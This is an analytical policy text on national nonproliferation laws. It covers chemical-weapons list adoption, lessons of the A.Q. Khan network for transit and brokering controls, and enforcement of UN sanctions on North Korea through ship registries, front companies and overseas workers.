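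New entries in the convention's strictest list of chemicals took effect for every member on 7 June 2020, which tested whether states keep their laws up to date. OPCW staff found that states bring the convention's lists into their law in at least four ways: they annex them to the act, annex them to regulations, merge them into a national control list, or simply refer to the convention. Five years later, the changes were in force domestically in 82 of the 193 members, including those where they applied automatically. All 23 Eastern European members have complete laws, but only 12 had the new entries in force, which shows that a complete law can become outdated. In Africa, 13 of 52 members had them in force. The OPCW does not break the results down by method, and it counts states that have not replied as pending, so the figures cannot prove that a reference works better than an annex.

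There is a serious legal objection to adopting a foreign list by reference. If the act adopts the list "as amended from time to time", a committee abroad can make a lawful sale a crime overnight, and some constitutions do not let parliament delegate that power. Traders must also be able to find the text, and the drafter must cite the right document. The UK's consolidated list, for example, carries a warning that it is for information only and has no legal force.

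The act can avoid most of these problems by naming one dated edition of a list and letting the minister adopt a later edition by gazette notice after a short review. It also includes a "catch-all" power to stop unlisted goods that officials have reason to think are meant for a weapons programme. If nobody issues the notice, the island still has the old list, which covers nearly everything on the new one.

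Under either design, the hardest task is still recognising the goods. One entry in Kenya's schedule covers the technology for making cooling holes in turbine parts, with limits on the area, shape and angle of the hole. No island customs post will have an engineer who can judge that. The state will need an arrangement with a larger country's licensing office, and the act should allow officers to hold a shipment while they wait for its answer.

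For the island, large committees and long schedules would be a poor use of four drafters, and the short act is the better choice.

Kenya has a better case for a full act because it has more industry and faces a local bomb threat. Its bill would put an intelligence officer on the fertiliser board and let the minister prescribe the concentration of fertiliser ingredients, provisions that no foreign template would have included.

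### How copied laws fail

Missing regulations are the easiest failure to see from outside, because governments publish their regulations. If an act is five years old and the gazette contains no forms, fees or starting date, nobody is using it. The OPCW's initial measures would not reveal this, because they include a legal basis for making regulations but not the regulations themselves.

A template from the wrong legal tradition is harder to spot. A common-law draft defines its terms at length in the act, while a civil-law country may put every offence in its penal code and rely on a general rule that treaty terms keep their treaty meaning. The OPCW has had to ask some states how their systems handle definitions before it could classify their laws. An outsider can look for offences that duplicate the penal code, or for powers given to an official whose post does not exist in that country.

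Sometimes the whole agency is missing. All but one of the convention's 193 members have named a national authority, but only 130 have a complete law, which suggests that designating an office is easy. A budget line, a staff list and a working telephone number are better evidence that the agency exists. Copied committees can fail less visibly. Kenya's committee has a quorum of two-thirds, so ten of its 14 members would have to meet before it could issue a licence. In a state where the same few senior officials sit on every committee, applications would pile up.

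An absence of prosecutions is the most ambiguous sign, because it may mean either that nobody enforces the act or that nobody in the country trades in the goods. Records of licence applications, refusals, inspections and detained shipments help to tell the two apart, because a working office will have handled some enquiries even in a quiet port.

### Whether the law has to come first

Critics of copied laws can point to isomorphic mimicry, in which a state adopts the form of an institution without its function. Laws are prone to this because the government gets credit when the act passes and faces the costs later. Some states with civil wars have complete chemical weapons laws, which fits this account. Officials at a trade-control forum in Manila also repeatedly told UNODA that licensing procedures and control lists alone are no longer enough to measure whether a system is effective.

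The argument for legislating first is that officials in a state under the rule of law cannot act without a law authorizing them. A customs officer who seizes a legal cargo may be sued, and a prosecutor cannot charge a broker with something that was not a crime when he did it. Even a law that has never been used lets the state respond when a case arises, which in a small country may happen once in ten years.

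Namibia shows that a copied law can be put to use. Its Prevention of Organised Crime Act of 2004 closely follows a South African act of 1998. The government did not bring it into force until 2009, and for those five years it would have seemed to exist only on paper. Prosecutors have since used it to freeze assets, including those of defendants in the Fishrot affair, in which they accuse former ministers of taking bribes for fishing quotas. The two countries share a legal tradition, so Namibian judges could draw on South African rulings. Namibia also had a reason to use the law, since the money at stake was its own. The example applies only partly to a weapons-trade act in a country with no weapons trade, because such a country has neither a steady flow of cases nor a victim at home.

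The two views conflict less over a short act than a long one. A dozen clauses and a borrowed list take little of a small drafting office's time, and give customs officers powers they may not need for years. A 54-clause act with a committee, a secretariat and a schedule of turbine parts takes up drafting and parliamentary time that the state could have spent on laws its courts would apply every week. A donor that pays for the longer version should also pay for the regulations and stay involved until the state has processed its first licence.

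## Controlling transit and brokering: lessons of the A.Q. Khan network

Export-control laws work best when a manufacturer applies for a licence to sell its own goods abroad. The supply network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan rarely gave officials such an application to review. Its members ordered parts from workshops in several countries, gathered them in Dubai and shipped them on. Many of the people who made the parts did not know what they were for. To stop such a trade, a state needs controls on transit, transshipment and brokering as well as on exports.

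### What the network sold

Khan's main product was the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to enrich it for reactor fuel or, at higher levels, for a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) traces the business to his early exposure to European technology, especially his knowledge of which companies sold the components. He used those supplier contacts first for Pakistan's programme and later for foreign customers.

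Iran was an early customer. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* dates the first reported offer to 1987, when Khan's associates met Iranian officials in Dubai and offered them drawings and as many as 2,000 centrifuges. In 1994 or 1995, Khan's associate B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, sent Iran two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan. Tahir later told Malaysian police that the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, in two briefcases.

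Libya wanted a whole nuclear programme. It bought hundreds of centrifuges, ordered 10,000 more and obtained drawings of a nuclear warhead, according to a Taipei Times (2004) account of a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It also received uranium gas and machines for its own workshop. Libya at first told inspectors that it had decided in 1995 to seek Khan's help with enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that the IAEA later dated the first contact to about a decade earlier than Libya had admitted.

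Less is publicly known about the network's dealings with North Korea. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists review of *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, names North Korea, Iran and Libya as countries to which the network marketed its goods. The study's editor, Mark Fitzpatrick, blames the network for the collapse of the Agreed Framework, the 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium programme. He also rejects the popular description of the network as a nuclear supermarket, because it sold centrifuge technology and, in at least one case, a weapon design.

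### What each place contributed

The network used trading companies in Dubai to receive goods and the city's port to ship them onward. Foreigners could own a company outright in the Jebel Ali Free Zone, which opened in 1985, and paid no duty on goods for re-export. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which includes Dubai, had no law on strategic trade until 2007, so its officials had little legal basis for stopping sensitive goods in transit.

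In **Malaysia**, the network used a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, run by Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), which had about 30 permanent staff. Tahir placed a single order worth about 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million at the time) and sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, to set up the machines. Tinner took back his drawings as each component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The staff believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia did not require a licence to export the parts or to arrange their sale.

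By Tahir's account, one Turkish businessman supplied Libya with electrical cabinets and voltage regulators, and another supplied a dynamo and an aluminium casting. Many factories use such equipment, so a control list would have been little help. Officials would have needed a catch-all power over unlisted goods and some reason to suspect the buyer.

The network worked with "private actors" in **South Africa**, according to AFP's report on *Nuclear Black Markets*. Tahir told the police that a German middleman tried to buy pipes there for the Libyan workshop but never obtained them, although Libya had already paid. A stop in South Africa could also hide where goods were going. In a separate case in October 2003, Asher Karni, a trader there, received 66 American switches that can detonate nuclear weapons. The switches then went through Dubai to Pakistan, and Karni pleaded guilty in a US court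 in 2004. The relevant control was a check on the final user before the goods moved on.

Switzerland, Germany, Britain and other European states supplied the know-how, the machine tools and many of the middlemen, some of whom had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Six of the seven main supplier countries that AFP listed from the London study were European, and the other was Japan. These countries had export controls and sometimes used them. In 2001, a British court convicted an exporter of illegally sending high-strength aluminium to Pakistan. The controls were weaker against a European who arranged a deal from Dubai, or against goods just outside the control lists. SCOPE's aluminium came from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company and needed no licence. Fitzpatrick wrote in a conference paper that the trade was often not explicitly illegal but exploited loopholes in national rules.

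### The BBC China and the Malaysian police report

On 4 October 2003, authorities in Taranto, Italy, searched the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and confiscated five containers of centrifuge parts. Tahir had sent the parts from Dubai in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. On 10 November, CIA and MI6 officers took the matter to the Royal Malaysia Police, which published its findings three months later in *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004).

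The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law, for three reasons:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty, as they read it, required Malaysia to report nuclear materials such as uranium, and did not cover centrifuge parts.
- Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement with the IAEA that extends reporting to some equipment.
- Malaysia's own Atomic Energy Licensing Act had no provision for controlling such components.

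The report warrants caution. Much of it rests on what Tahir told the police. VOA, the US government broadcaster, reported at the time that the prime minister's son was the major shareholder in SCOPE's parent group. The police also cleared the company without mentioning any action against Tahir, and stressed that most of the middlemen came from European countries with stricter obligations than Malaysia's. But the finding about Malaysian law depends on the text of the statute, not on Tahir's honesty. Even if SCOPE's managers had known what the parts were for, the licensing act would not have covered the export.

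The report also shows how hard it can be for any customs service to identify centrifuge parts. Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and nuclear research institute examined photographs of the seized items and could not confirm that they were centrifuge parts, because other industries use similar ones. To identify the parts, both bodies would have needed to know about the network first. Tahir claimed that another consignment for the Libyan workshop was on the same ship and went through, and that he sent Libya more equipment via Dubai two weeks after the seizure. The police found this suspicious. If Tahir was telling the truth, a simpler explanation is that the inspectors had a tip about only five containers.

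### Why the hubs were not the poorest states

The Khan network did not rely on the world's poorest countries. The UAE was rich, Malaysia was a middle-income manufacturer, and several of the supplier countries were among the wealthiest anywhere. This suggests that poverty was not what made a state vulnerable to the network.

*Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (Dunne 2012), by a former head of counter-proliferation policy at Britain's customs service, gives five reasons why traffickers kept returning to the UAE. The country was stable and had good infrastructure, it had old trading links with states that wanted weapons technology, foreigners could easily set up lightly regulated companies there, it had become the biggest transit hub in the Middle East, and it had no strategic trade law before 2007. Only the last of these was a gap that legislation could fill, and most governments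 would like to have the other four.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Let a country's exposure be *u* × (1 − *c*), where *u* is its usefulness to a trafficker and *c* is the strength of its controls, both between 0 and 1. A busy port with *u* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5 has an exposure of 0.45. A poor state with few ships and no controls, with *u* = 0.1 and *c* = 0, has an exposure of 0.1. Raising the port's controls from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces its exposure by 0.18, while perfect controls in the poor state would reduce its exposure by only 0.1. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, by contrast, the poor state would set the level of security for everyone.

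A defender of universal duties can fairly reply that "weakest" refers to controls, not income. Malaysia and the UAE both lacked the laws that resolution 1540 soon required, and a rule for rich countries alone might have missed them. The resolution also reached governments that had long resisted. A former US coordinator for the resolution recalls in a Stimson Center essay that before 2001 many officials in emerging supplier countries thought they made or traded few sensitive items, and that most were wrong. That is a stronger argument for asking every state to check its exposure than for asking every state to build the same system.

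The Khan case has limits as evidence. His customers were governments that needed precision parts in large numbers, which only industrial countries could make. A smuggler who needs a quiet anchorage or a ship's flag might work through very different countries. Investigators also found the network where they had intelligence, so a similar trade through a country nobody was watching could have gone unrecorded.

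### What transit and brokering controls require

Goods in transit stay on the ship, aircraft or lorry that brought them, while transshipped goods change carriers. Neither kind enters the local market, and the companies that own them may have no office in the country. Export licensing is easier to run because the exporter does much of the work.

| | Export licence | Transit or transshipment control | Brokering control |
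|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The exporter, by applying | Usually customs, by picking out a shipment | The broker, if he is honest; otherwise investigators |
| What officials can examine | Technical details and a named buyer | A short cargo description and a closed container | Contracts, messages and payments |
| Time available | Weeks, while the exporter waits | Often only until the next sailing | The deal may be over before anyone hears of it |
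| Who is within reach of the courts | A local company | Perhaps only a freight agent | Someone who may live in one country and be a citizen of another |

To control transit, customs officers need cargo data before the ship arrives and a way to pick a handful of containers out of thousands. They also need the legal power to open goods that are only passing through. Somebody has to identify the contents and, if they are not on a control list, find evidence of what the buyer wants them for. Meanwhile the port has to store the container, whose owner may sue if the suspicion proves wrong.

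Dunne describes a 2006 dispute in which the United States pressed the UAE to inspect a container bound for Iran because it suspected the container held American aluminium sheeting. The UAE refused, saying it had no legal grounds to search goods in transit. It suggested US warships intercept the cargo in the Gulf, and that Washington obtain a Security Council resolution that would give every port a reason to act. Dunne thinks the Gulf states' common customs law may have allowed an inspection. But even if officials had found the aluminium, they could not have seized it, because it was on no international control list and the Americans had given them no evidence of a weapons use.

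Brokering leaves customs with even less to inspect than transit does, and the evidence is more likely to be at a bank than at a port. Tahir was a Sri Lankan citizen who lived in Dubai and had permanent residency in Malaysia. He and Khan met the Libyans in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai. A law limited to deals made on Malaysian soil would not have covered most of this activity, so a state that wants to reach such people must extend its criminal law to what its citizens or residents do abroad. The Star's *Integrated controls on shipment of strategic goods* (2021) counted Malaysia as one of only three Southeast Asian states whose export-control law covered conduct abroad.

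Dunne cites a British estimate that the staff who ran export licensing in 2010 cost about €10 million, not counting any spending on ports or investigators. A small state could manage with a much smaller office, but it would still need foreign intelligence to know which containers to open.

### The UAE's law of 2007

In December 2004 the UAE told the 1540 Committee that it expected to finish a draft export law "in the very near future", but it did not enact the law until August 2007. American diplomats pressed for it throughout that period. In February 2007 the US government proposed a new category of countries for which US exporters would need extra licences, and made clear that it had the UAE in mind. A US embassy cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, records that the UAE modelled the law's strategic-goods provisions on the law of Singapore, another trading hub.

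The law's text was fairly complete, but the annexed list of goods it referred to was missing. The UAE government amended the law within a year and set up a licensing committee in 2009. By March 2012 it had still not published the list or adopted the implementing regulations. Some of the delay was understandable. Each of the seven emirates had its own customs administration, and Iran took 17 per cent of the UAE's re-exports in 2010, so a badly designed system could have seriously damaged trade.

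Dunne argues that the UAE's plan for nuclear power did more to advance its export controls than the Khan scandal had. From 2008 the government needed to convince foreign partners that equipment for its reactors would not end up in a neighbour's weapons programme, so controls now served its own interests. It planned to license imports as well as exports of sensitive goods, so that officials would know what had entered the country before anyone tried to send it on. This would work better if European governments shared details of the licences they granted for sales to the UAE. The UAE had asked them to, but in late 2011 none was doing so regularly.

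Enforcement began before the system was complete. In 2008 UAE authorities stopped shipments of zirconium, titanium and specialised aluminium, in one case acting on American intelligence, and in 2009 they seized North Korean arms bound for Iran. Convictions were harder to get. A cable published by WikiLeaks (2009) mentions a zirconium case that was tried under the new law and dismissed. Officials often relied on other powers, such as cancelling a trader's visa or business licence. Dunne found that the authorities had closed 41 bank accounts under laws against money laundering and terrorist financing. The press had misreported this in 2010 as the closure of more than 40 companies for illegal dealing in sensitive goods.

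The Wisconsin Project lists diversion cases through the UAE as late as 2017, so the law did not end the trade. These cases do not show that the law failed, because many of the entries come from American prosecutions and their number partly reflects how hard US investigators were looking. The controls do not seem to have ruined the port, since the US Commerce Department's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide* still describes a thriving re-export business. In 2021 the UAE government issued a new law, *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation*.

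### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, reports that Malaysian ports grew noticeably more popular with traffickers after Dubai tightened its transshipment controls under foreign pressure. This partly supports the weakest-link argument, because it suggests that smugglers change countries in response to controls. But they moved to another place with busy ports and weak laws rather than to the poorest state available.

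Malaysia took longer than the UAE to legislate. According to *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*, a guide from the Malaysian business association MASSA, the government began work on a law in 2005, citing resolution 1540. Parliament did not pass the act until 2010, more than six years after the search at Taranto. The controls offered Malaysia little security benefit, and it feared they would hurt its exports. But a new prime minister, Najib Razak, wanted closer relations with Washington, and in April 2010 President Obama congratulated him on his stance on weapons of mass destruction. The prospect of better relations probably did more to bring about the law than the scandal, which had embarrassed an earlier government without producing one.

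Malaysia's strategic trade act covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering. Violations carry prison terms of at least five years, and a possible death sentence if they lead to deaths, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia finally adopts national export controls*. The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) allowed customs officers, police, the coastguard and the communications regulator to enforce the act. Yet some of the agencies that understood the goods best had no enforcement powers. Conventus Law (2017), a legal news service, describes an amending bill that would give such powers to the nuclear licensing board, which already reviewed licence applications, and to the central bank for offences involving finance.

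Under this act, Tahir's deal would have counted as brokering, and the police could not have closed the SCOPE case by saying that no Malaysian law applied. It is less certain that anyone would have noticed the deal in time, since the factory's managers saw an ordinary order and the country's nuclear experts could not identify the parts. BIS, the US export-control agency, has since praised the act's legal framework and Malaysia's technical staff, but neither shows how many traffickers Malaysia has caught.

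In July 2025 the government used the act to restrict the export, transshipment and transit of advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. That year the trade ministry, MITI, was also reviewing the whole act, partly to close technical gaps in enforcement.

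## Enforcing sanctions: North Korea's use of weakly policed states

Since December 2017, UN sanctions have banned the export of almost any industrial machine to North Korea, so customs officers do not have to work out what a pump is for, as they would have had to in the Khan case. Their problem is recognising a ship, bank account or building firm as North Korean when the country's agents have hidden the connection. In some cases, the host country's government already knew of the connection and wanted the deal.

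### What an ordinary state has to do

The Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. They amend one another, so an official deciding whether to deregister a ship has to read several together. Most of an ordinary state's duties appear in two later ones, *Resolution 2321 (2016)* and *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, or in earlier paragraphs that these two cite.

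| Subject | What the state must do | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Freeze the funds of listed people and companies and of anyone acting for them; limit each North Korean mission and each diplomat to one bank account | Banks that check the list, and somebody who compares accounts across banks |
| Military ties | Buy no arms or military training from North Korea | A decision by the government itself |
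| Cargo | Inspect all cargo that comes from North Korea, is going there, or that North Koreans brokered | Advance cargo data and inspectors |
| Ships | Strike off any ship that North Korea owns, controls or operates, and any ship reasonably suspected of sanctions violations; impound suspect ships in port | Access to the registry's files, and a way to trace owners |
| Workers | Send home North Koreans who earn income in the country by December 2019, unless refugee or human rights law forbids it | Visa and employment records |
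| Reports | Report within 90 days on measures taken, and twice more on workers | An official with time to write |

A government can end an arms contract with North Korea by letter, but it cannot remove a disguised North Korean ship from its registry until someone has traced the owner. This difference helps distinguish states that were unable to enforce sanctions from those that were unwilling.

Unlike resolutions 1373 and 1540, resolution 2397 requires states to report. It also asked the Panel of Experts, which investigated for the Council's North Korea sanctions committee, to help states do so.

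States can fairly easily tell officials about the rules. The Philippine Bureau of Customs' memorandum *United Nations Security Council Res. No. 2270* (2016) repeats the Council's ban on admitting a ship to port when the state has "reasonable grounds" to link it to a listed person or a banned cargo. But a harbour official can apply that ban only if someone tells him who owns the ship.

### Mansudae in Namibia

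Mansudae Overseas Projects, a North Korean construction firm, built many of Namibia's most prominent state buildings. According to 38 North's *The 2016 UN Panel of Experts Report* (2016), the contracts began around 2000 with a war memorial outside Windhoek. Later contracts covered the State House, two museums, the defence ministry's headquarters, two military bases and a munitions factory.

Not all of North Korea's work in Namibia broke UN rules. The memorial was complete by 2002, four years before the first sanctions, and the Council did not ban North Korean statues until November 2016. The munitions factory is a much clearer violation. Grobler's *What are the North Koreans up to in Namibia?* dates its construction to between 2009 and 2014, after sanctions had begun.

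When the Panel reported the military projects in 2016, Namibia's government rejected its findings. A week later, the deputy prime minister confirmed that the North Koreans had built the factory (Defense News, *Namibia confirms North Korean built arms and ammunition factory*, 2016). Oakford reported for VICE News that Namibian officials had already admitted North Korea's involvement to the Panel's investigators.

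Namibia's government wanted this deal. As the customer, it knew about the contract without needing customs officers or foreign intelligence, and it could have stopped the work without creating a new agency. Officials may have misunderstood the sanctions because a construction contract does not look like an arms purchase, though this is much less plausible for a munitions factory than for a museum. The Panel also named Uganda among the African countries where North Korea had supplied arms, training or military construction. A government that hires foreign military trainers also knows where they come from.

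Being named had some effect on Namibia, which said by October 2017 that it had ended its contracts with Mansudae and with KOMID, a North Korean arms dealer, for as long as UN sanctions lasted. It said it had also invited the UN Panel of Experts to visit. But Africanews' *Namibia denies claims that it is maintaining ties with North Korea* (2017) also quotes Hugh Griffiths, then head of the Panel, as saying that Namibia had left specific questions unanswered for more than a year.

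It is less clear that all the work stopped. An undated NK News report describes a visit to Windhoek, where Mansudae was building a headquarters for Namibia's intelligence service. Grobler and Choy, in *North Korea may have continued Namibian Air Force job*, suggest that another military project may have continued. Five years after exposing the factory, the UN Panel of Experts (2021) was still investigating Mansudae's group of companies and North Koreans working in sub-Saharan Africa.

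Other African cases are harder to judge. Equatorial Guinea told the UN that it had sent its North Korean workers home. NK News' *North Korean IT workers active in Equatorial Guinea despite 2019 ban* reports that, more than three years later, an unnamed UN member state told the Panel that 13 North Korean IT workers were living there. A government could miss 13 IT workers more easily than a construction site in the Republic of Congo where dozens of North Koreans reportedly rioted because their return home had been postponed (Asia Business Daily, *North Korean Workers Riot in Africa Following China*), which it could hardly miss. Radio Free Asia's *Stranded worker, closed embassy offer clues to lives of North Koreans overseas* (2024) describes a worker who was still in Senegal more than four years after the deadline.

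### Ship registries in private hands

Merchant ships sail under the flag of a state, which is supposed to police them. An open registry lets foreign owners use the flag for a fee, sometimes only a few thousand dollars. *Flagging down North Korea on the High Seas*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that some small states without the staff to run a registry have handed it to foreign companies. This brings in money but adds another layer between the government and the ship's real owner.

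North Korea used the Cambodian flag in this way. In 2016 Egyptian authorities stopped the Jie Shun, a ship carrying North Korean grenades declared as parts for an underwater pump. The Panel concluded that North Korea had exploited both the flag and third-country managers, according to The Maritime Executive's *North Korean ships continue to flout sanctions*.

Some of the people involved also had experience in the registry business. RUSI's *The Sailors of Panama* (2019) found that one Chinese national, whom the Panel had called a key player in the Jie Shun case, had worked as an authorised official for Panama Maritime Documentation Services. Other reports had linked him to flag registries. A state that leaves its register to private agents may therefore be relying on the smugglers' business contacts to detect the smuggling.

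The main cause of weak enforcement here seems to be a lack of means, but registries earn fees that could pay for a clerk and a ship-tracking service. Griffiths told The Korea Times (2023) that smugglers chose some Pacific registries because they knew nobody there was monitoring the ships. A government that keeps the fees and hires no one to check is choosing not to monitor its ships, even if it never wanted to help North Korea.

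Cambodia shut its open registry just after the Jie Shun incident. The closure meant giving up fees, which is fair evidence that the government was not protecting the arms trade. It was also an unusually durable response, because a state without an open registry doesn't need to keep inspecting foreign-owned ships.

But the ship owners could register elsewhere. Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule fits flags better than most subjects in the resolutions, because a smuggler needs only one registry in the world to accept a ship. The Council tried to prevent this by forbidding states to register a ship that another state had struck off for its North Korean links, but the ban works only if the next registry checks the ship's history. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* reports that "flag-hopping", moving a ship quickly from one registry to another, reached a peak in 2025,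 mainly among ships serving Russia and Iran.

Smugglers can also register ships with fake national registries. The Diplomat's *Fake Flags at Sea* (2018) warned of these registries as part of a wider pattern of ship identity fraud that North Korea was exploiting. *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*, from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, lists cases that misused the names of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Fiji, Nauru, Samoa, Tanzania and others. In a more recent fraud, which served the Russian oil trade, a fake registry for landlocked Malawi flagged at least four tankers under sanctions. At least eight ships were also using Timor-Leste's flag without permission. Placing another duty on Malawi would achieve nothing here. Lloyd's List argues that neither country has any real means to respond, so enforcement falls to states that can police the sea.

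### Front companies and local banks

The UN Panel of Experts (2019) called financial sanctions "some of the most poorly implemented" measures against North Korea. Representatives of North Korean banks were working in at least five countries with little apparent fear of arrest. North Korea's military intelligence agency was moving money from closed accounts in the European Union to banks in Asia. These transfers are some of the better evidence that offenders respond to strong controls by moving their activity to other countries.

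Two networks of front companies show how hard it is to enforce sanctions on North Korea. Glocom sold military communications equipment, and the Malaysia-Korea Partners group ran businesses abroad that earned money for the North Korean government. To a bank, such a customer can look like an ordinary local company with a local director. The rule limiting North Korean diplomats to one bank account each is also hard to enforce. A diplomat can open accounts at three banks without any of them seeing a violation, so someone at the central bank has to compare the banks' records.

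A bank that opens such an account may well not know who its customer is, because front companies exist to hide that. Ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation once the Panel publishes the company's name. Both networks were still operating in 2019, despite earlier Panel reports on them. This shows that at least some host governments had been told about the networks and had not stopped them, but it doesn't show whether those governments were unwilling or unable to act. Better evidence would be whether regulators froze the named accounts, whether police asked other countries for help, and whether the same people soon reappeared under a new company name.

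Banks also cannot detect cash and valuables that people carry across borders. In 2023 the UN Panel of Experts expected North Koreans to carry more of both as the country reopened after the pandemic. Resolution 2321 counts personal luggage as cargo that states must inspect, so the job of finding these items returns to customs. FATF's measures on proliferation financing cover the banks' part of enforcement.

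### Counting the states involved

David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, have repeatedly used the Panel's reports to list and count every state involved in proven or alleged violations.

| Tally | States |
|---|---|
| First count, published December 2017 | 49 |
| January to September 2017 | 52 |
| February 2018 to February 2019 | 56 |
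| February 2019 to February 2020 | 62 |

The first figure comes from *Countries Involved in Violating UNSC Resolutions on North Korea* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2017), and the second from *52 Countries Involved in Violating UNSC Resolutions on North Korea* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2018). The later figures come from *56 countries involved in violating UNSC Resolutions on North Korea* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019) and Al Bawaba's *How Many Countries Are Breaking UN Sanctions on North Korea?*, which summarises the 2020 count.

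The rise from 49 to 62 countries does not prove that enforcement got worse. The periods differ in length, the Council added new duties in December 2017, and the count depends on where the Panel looked. Each state also counts once, whether its army bought North Korean weapons or one of its companies was deceived by a false end user. In the first tally, 13 governments took part in military violations, while 13 other countries seem to have broken the rules by accident. Delano's *49 countries have violated sanctions North Korea* places Canada and Switzerland in the second group.

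The states with the most alleged violations are not mainly poor. The 2020 study found more than 250 alleged violations, of which China had over 60 and Hong Kong over 20, together about a third. Sierra Leone, Russia and Indonesia each had at least ten, and India, Italy, Singapore and Vietnam each had more than five.

The Institute for Science and International Security publishes the Peddling Peril Index, which ranks national controls on strategic trade. The 2021/2022 edition scored 200 countries and entities out of 1,300 points on international commitments, legislation, monitoring of trade, controls on proliferation financing, and enforcement. The index measures a state's commitment and ability to control trade rather than how much illegal trade gets through, so a high score does not guarantee that a state will stop a determined buyer. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) acknowledge in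 *A Strategic Challenge* that Russia's attempts to obtain restricted goods after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine tested even countries with strong systems.

### Where most of the money comes from

The strongest objection to concentrating on weakly policed states is that North Korea earns most of its money elsewhere. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments, took over much of the Panel's work. Its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries and earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

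China hosts an estimated 20,000 to 70,000 North Korean workers and Russia 15,000 to 30,000. That leaves roughly 600 to 1,280 in all other countries, less than 2 per cent of the total. If those workers earn as much as the rest, sending them all home would cost North Korea about $8 million to $10 million a year. This estimate could be too low if many of them work in IT, since, according to the MSMT, IT workers in China and Russia can earn up to $10,000 a month.

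China and Russia have the means to find North Korean workers. Between 2023 and 2025, 10,000 to 20,000 workers went home from China, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), the Russian government created a student visa scheme to disguise workers, some of whom build military drones in Russian factories. North Korean state media accused the MSMT of fabricating the report and presenting normal economic cooperation as illegal (Lee, 2026, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*).

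Cryptocurrency theft brings in more money than overseas labour and depends even less on poor states. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* reports that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, including $1.4 billion from a single exchange, Bybit. The US State Department later put the total for the year at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). That is at least two and a half times the highest estimate for overseas labour, though the hackers may not be able to spend everything they steal.

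North Korean IT workers also target employers in rich economies. They hide their identities to get remote jobs, then sometimes steal data or cryptocurrency from their employers. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint statement on North Korean IT Workers* adds that they increasingly use AI to do so. Better customs controls in Africa or the Pacific would not stop a company in California from hiring one of them.

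Weakly policed states are still useful to North Korea for registering ships and opening bank accounts for front companies, since a country can provide these services without much trade of its own. VOA (2019) distinguished states that lacked the knowledge and resources to comply from China and Russia, which it called outright violators. Only the first group would benefit from training.

### Monitoring after the Panel

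Russia had helped create the duties that the Panel monitored. In 2016 it voted for resolution 2270, which the Security Council adopted unanimously (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2016). In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April. The sanctions remain in force, so states must still enforce them, but the Panel no longer investigates whether they do.

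The Panel did investigative work that no ministry in a small state could do. It named ships and companies, published evidence of who was behind them, and questioned the governments concerned. Resolution 2397 also gave it a role in speeding up states' requests to each other for shipping information. A registry with two employees could not have traced the Jie Shun's managers, but it could use the Panel's report to refuse their next ship.

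Eleven governments set up the MSMT in October 2024: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Its first report, in 2025, covered arms transfers and military training between North Korea and Russia. The second, in October 2025, covered cyber theft and IT workers. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) rated it among the most comprehensive accounts of North Korea's cyber operations, with information from governments, private companies and open sources. The third report, on labour, followed on 16 September 2026.

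One clear advantage of the new team is that Russia cannot veto it. The team also warned 35 countries before publishing the labour report, which gave them a chance to act before it embarrassed them. It included answers that contained new and substantive information, and offered to publicise evidence of investigations or repatriations. The warning itself may help a government that did not know about its North Korean workers.

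The MSMT's evidence is harder to check than its confident tone suggests. The team relies on information from its members and open sources, and says it cannot independently verify every media report it uses. The highest estimate of the number of workers is nearly three times the lowest. All 11 members are wealthy states and none is in Africa or Latin America, so a government that dislikes a finding can dismiss it as the work of North Korea's opponents. The Panel's findings were harder to dismiss this way because the whole Council had appointed it.

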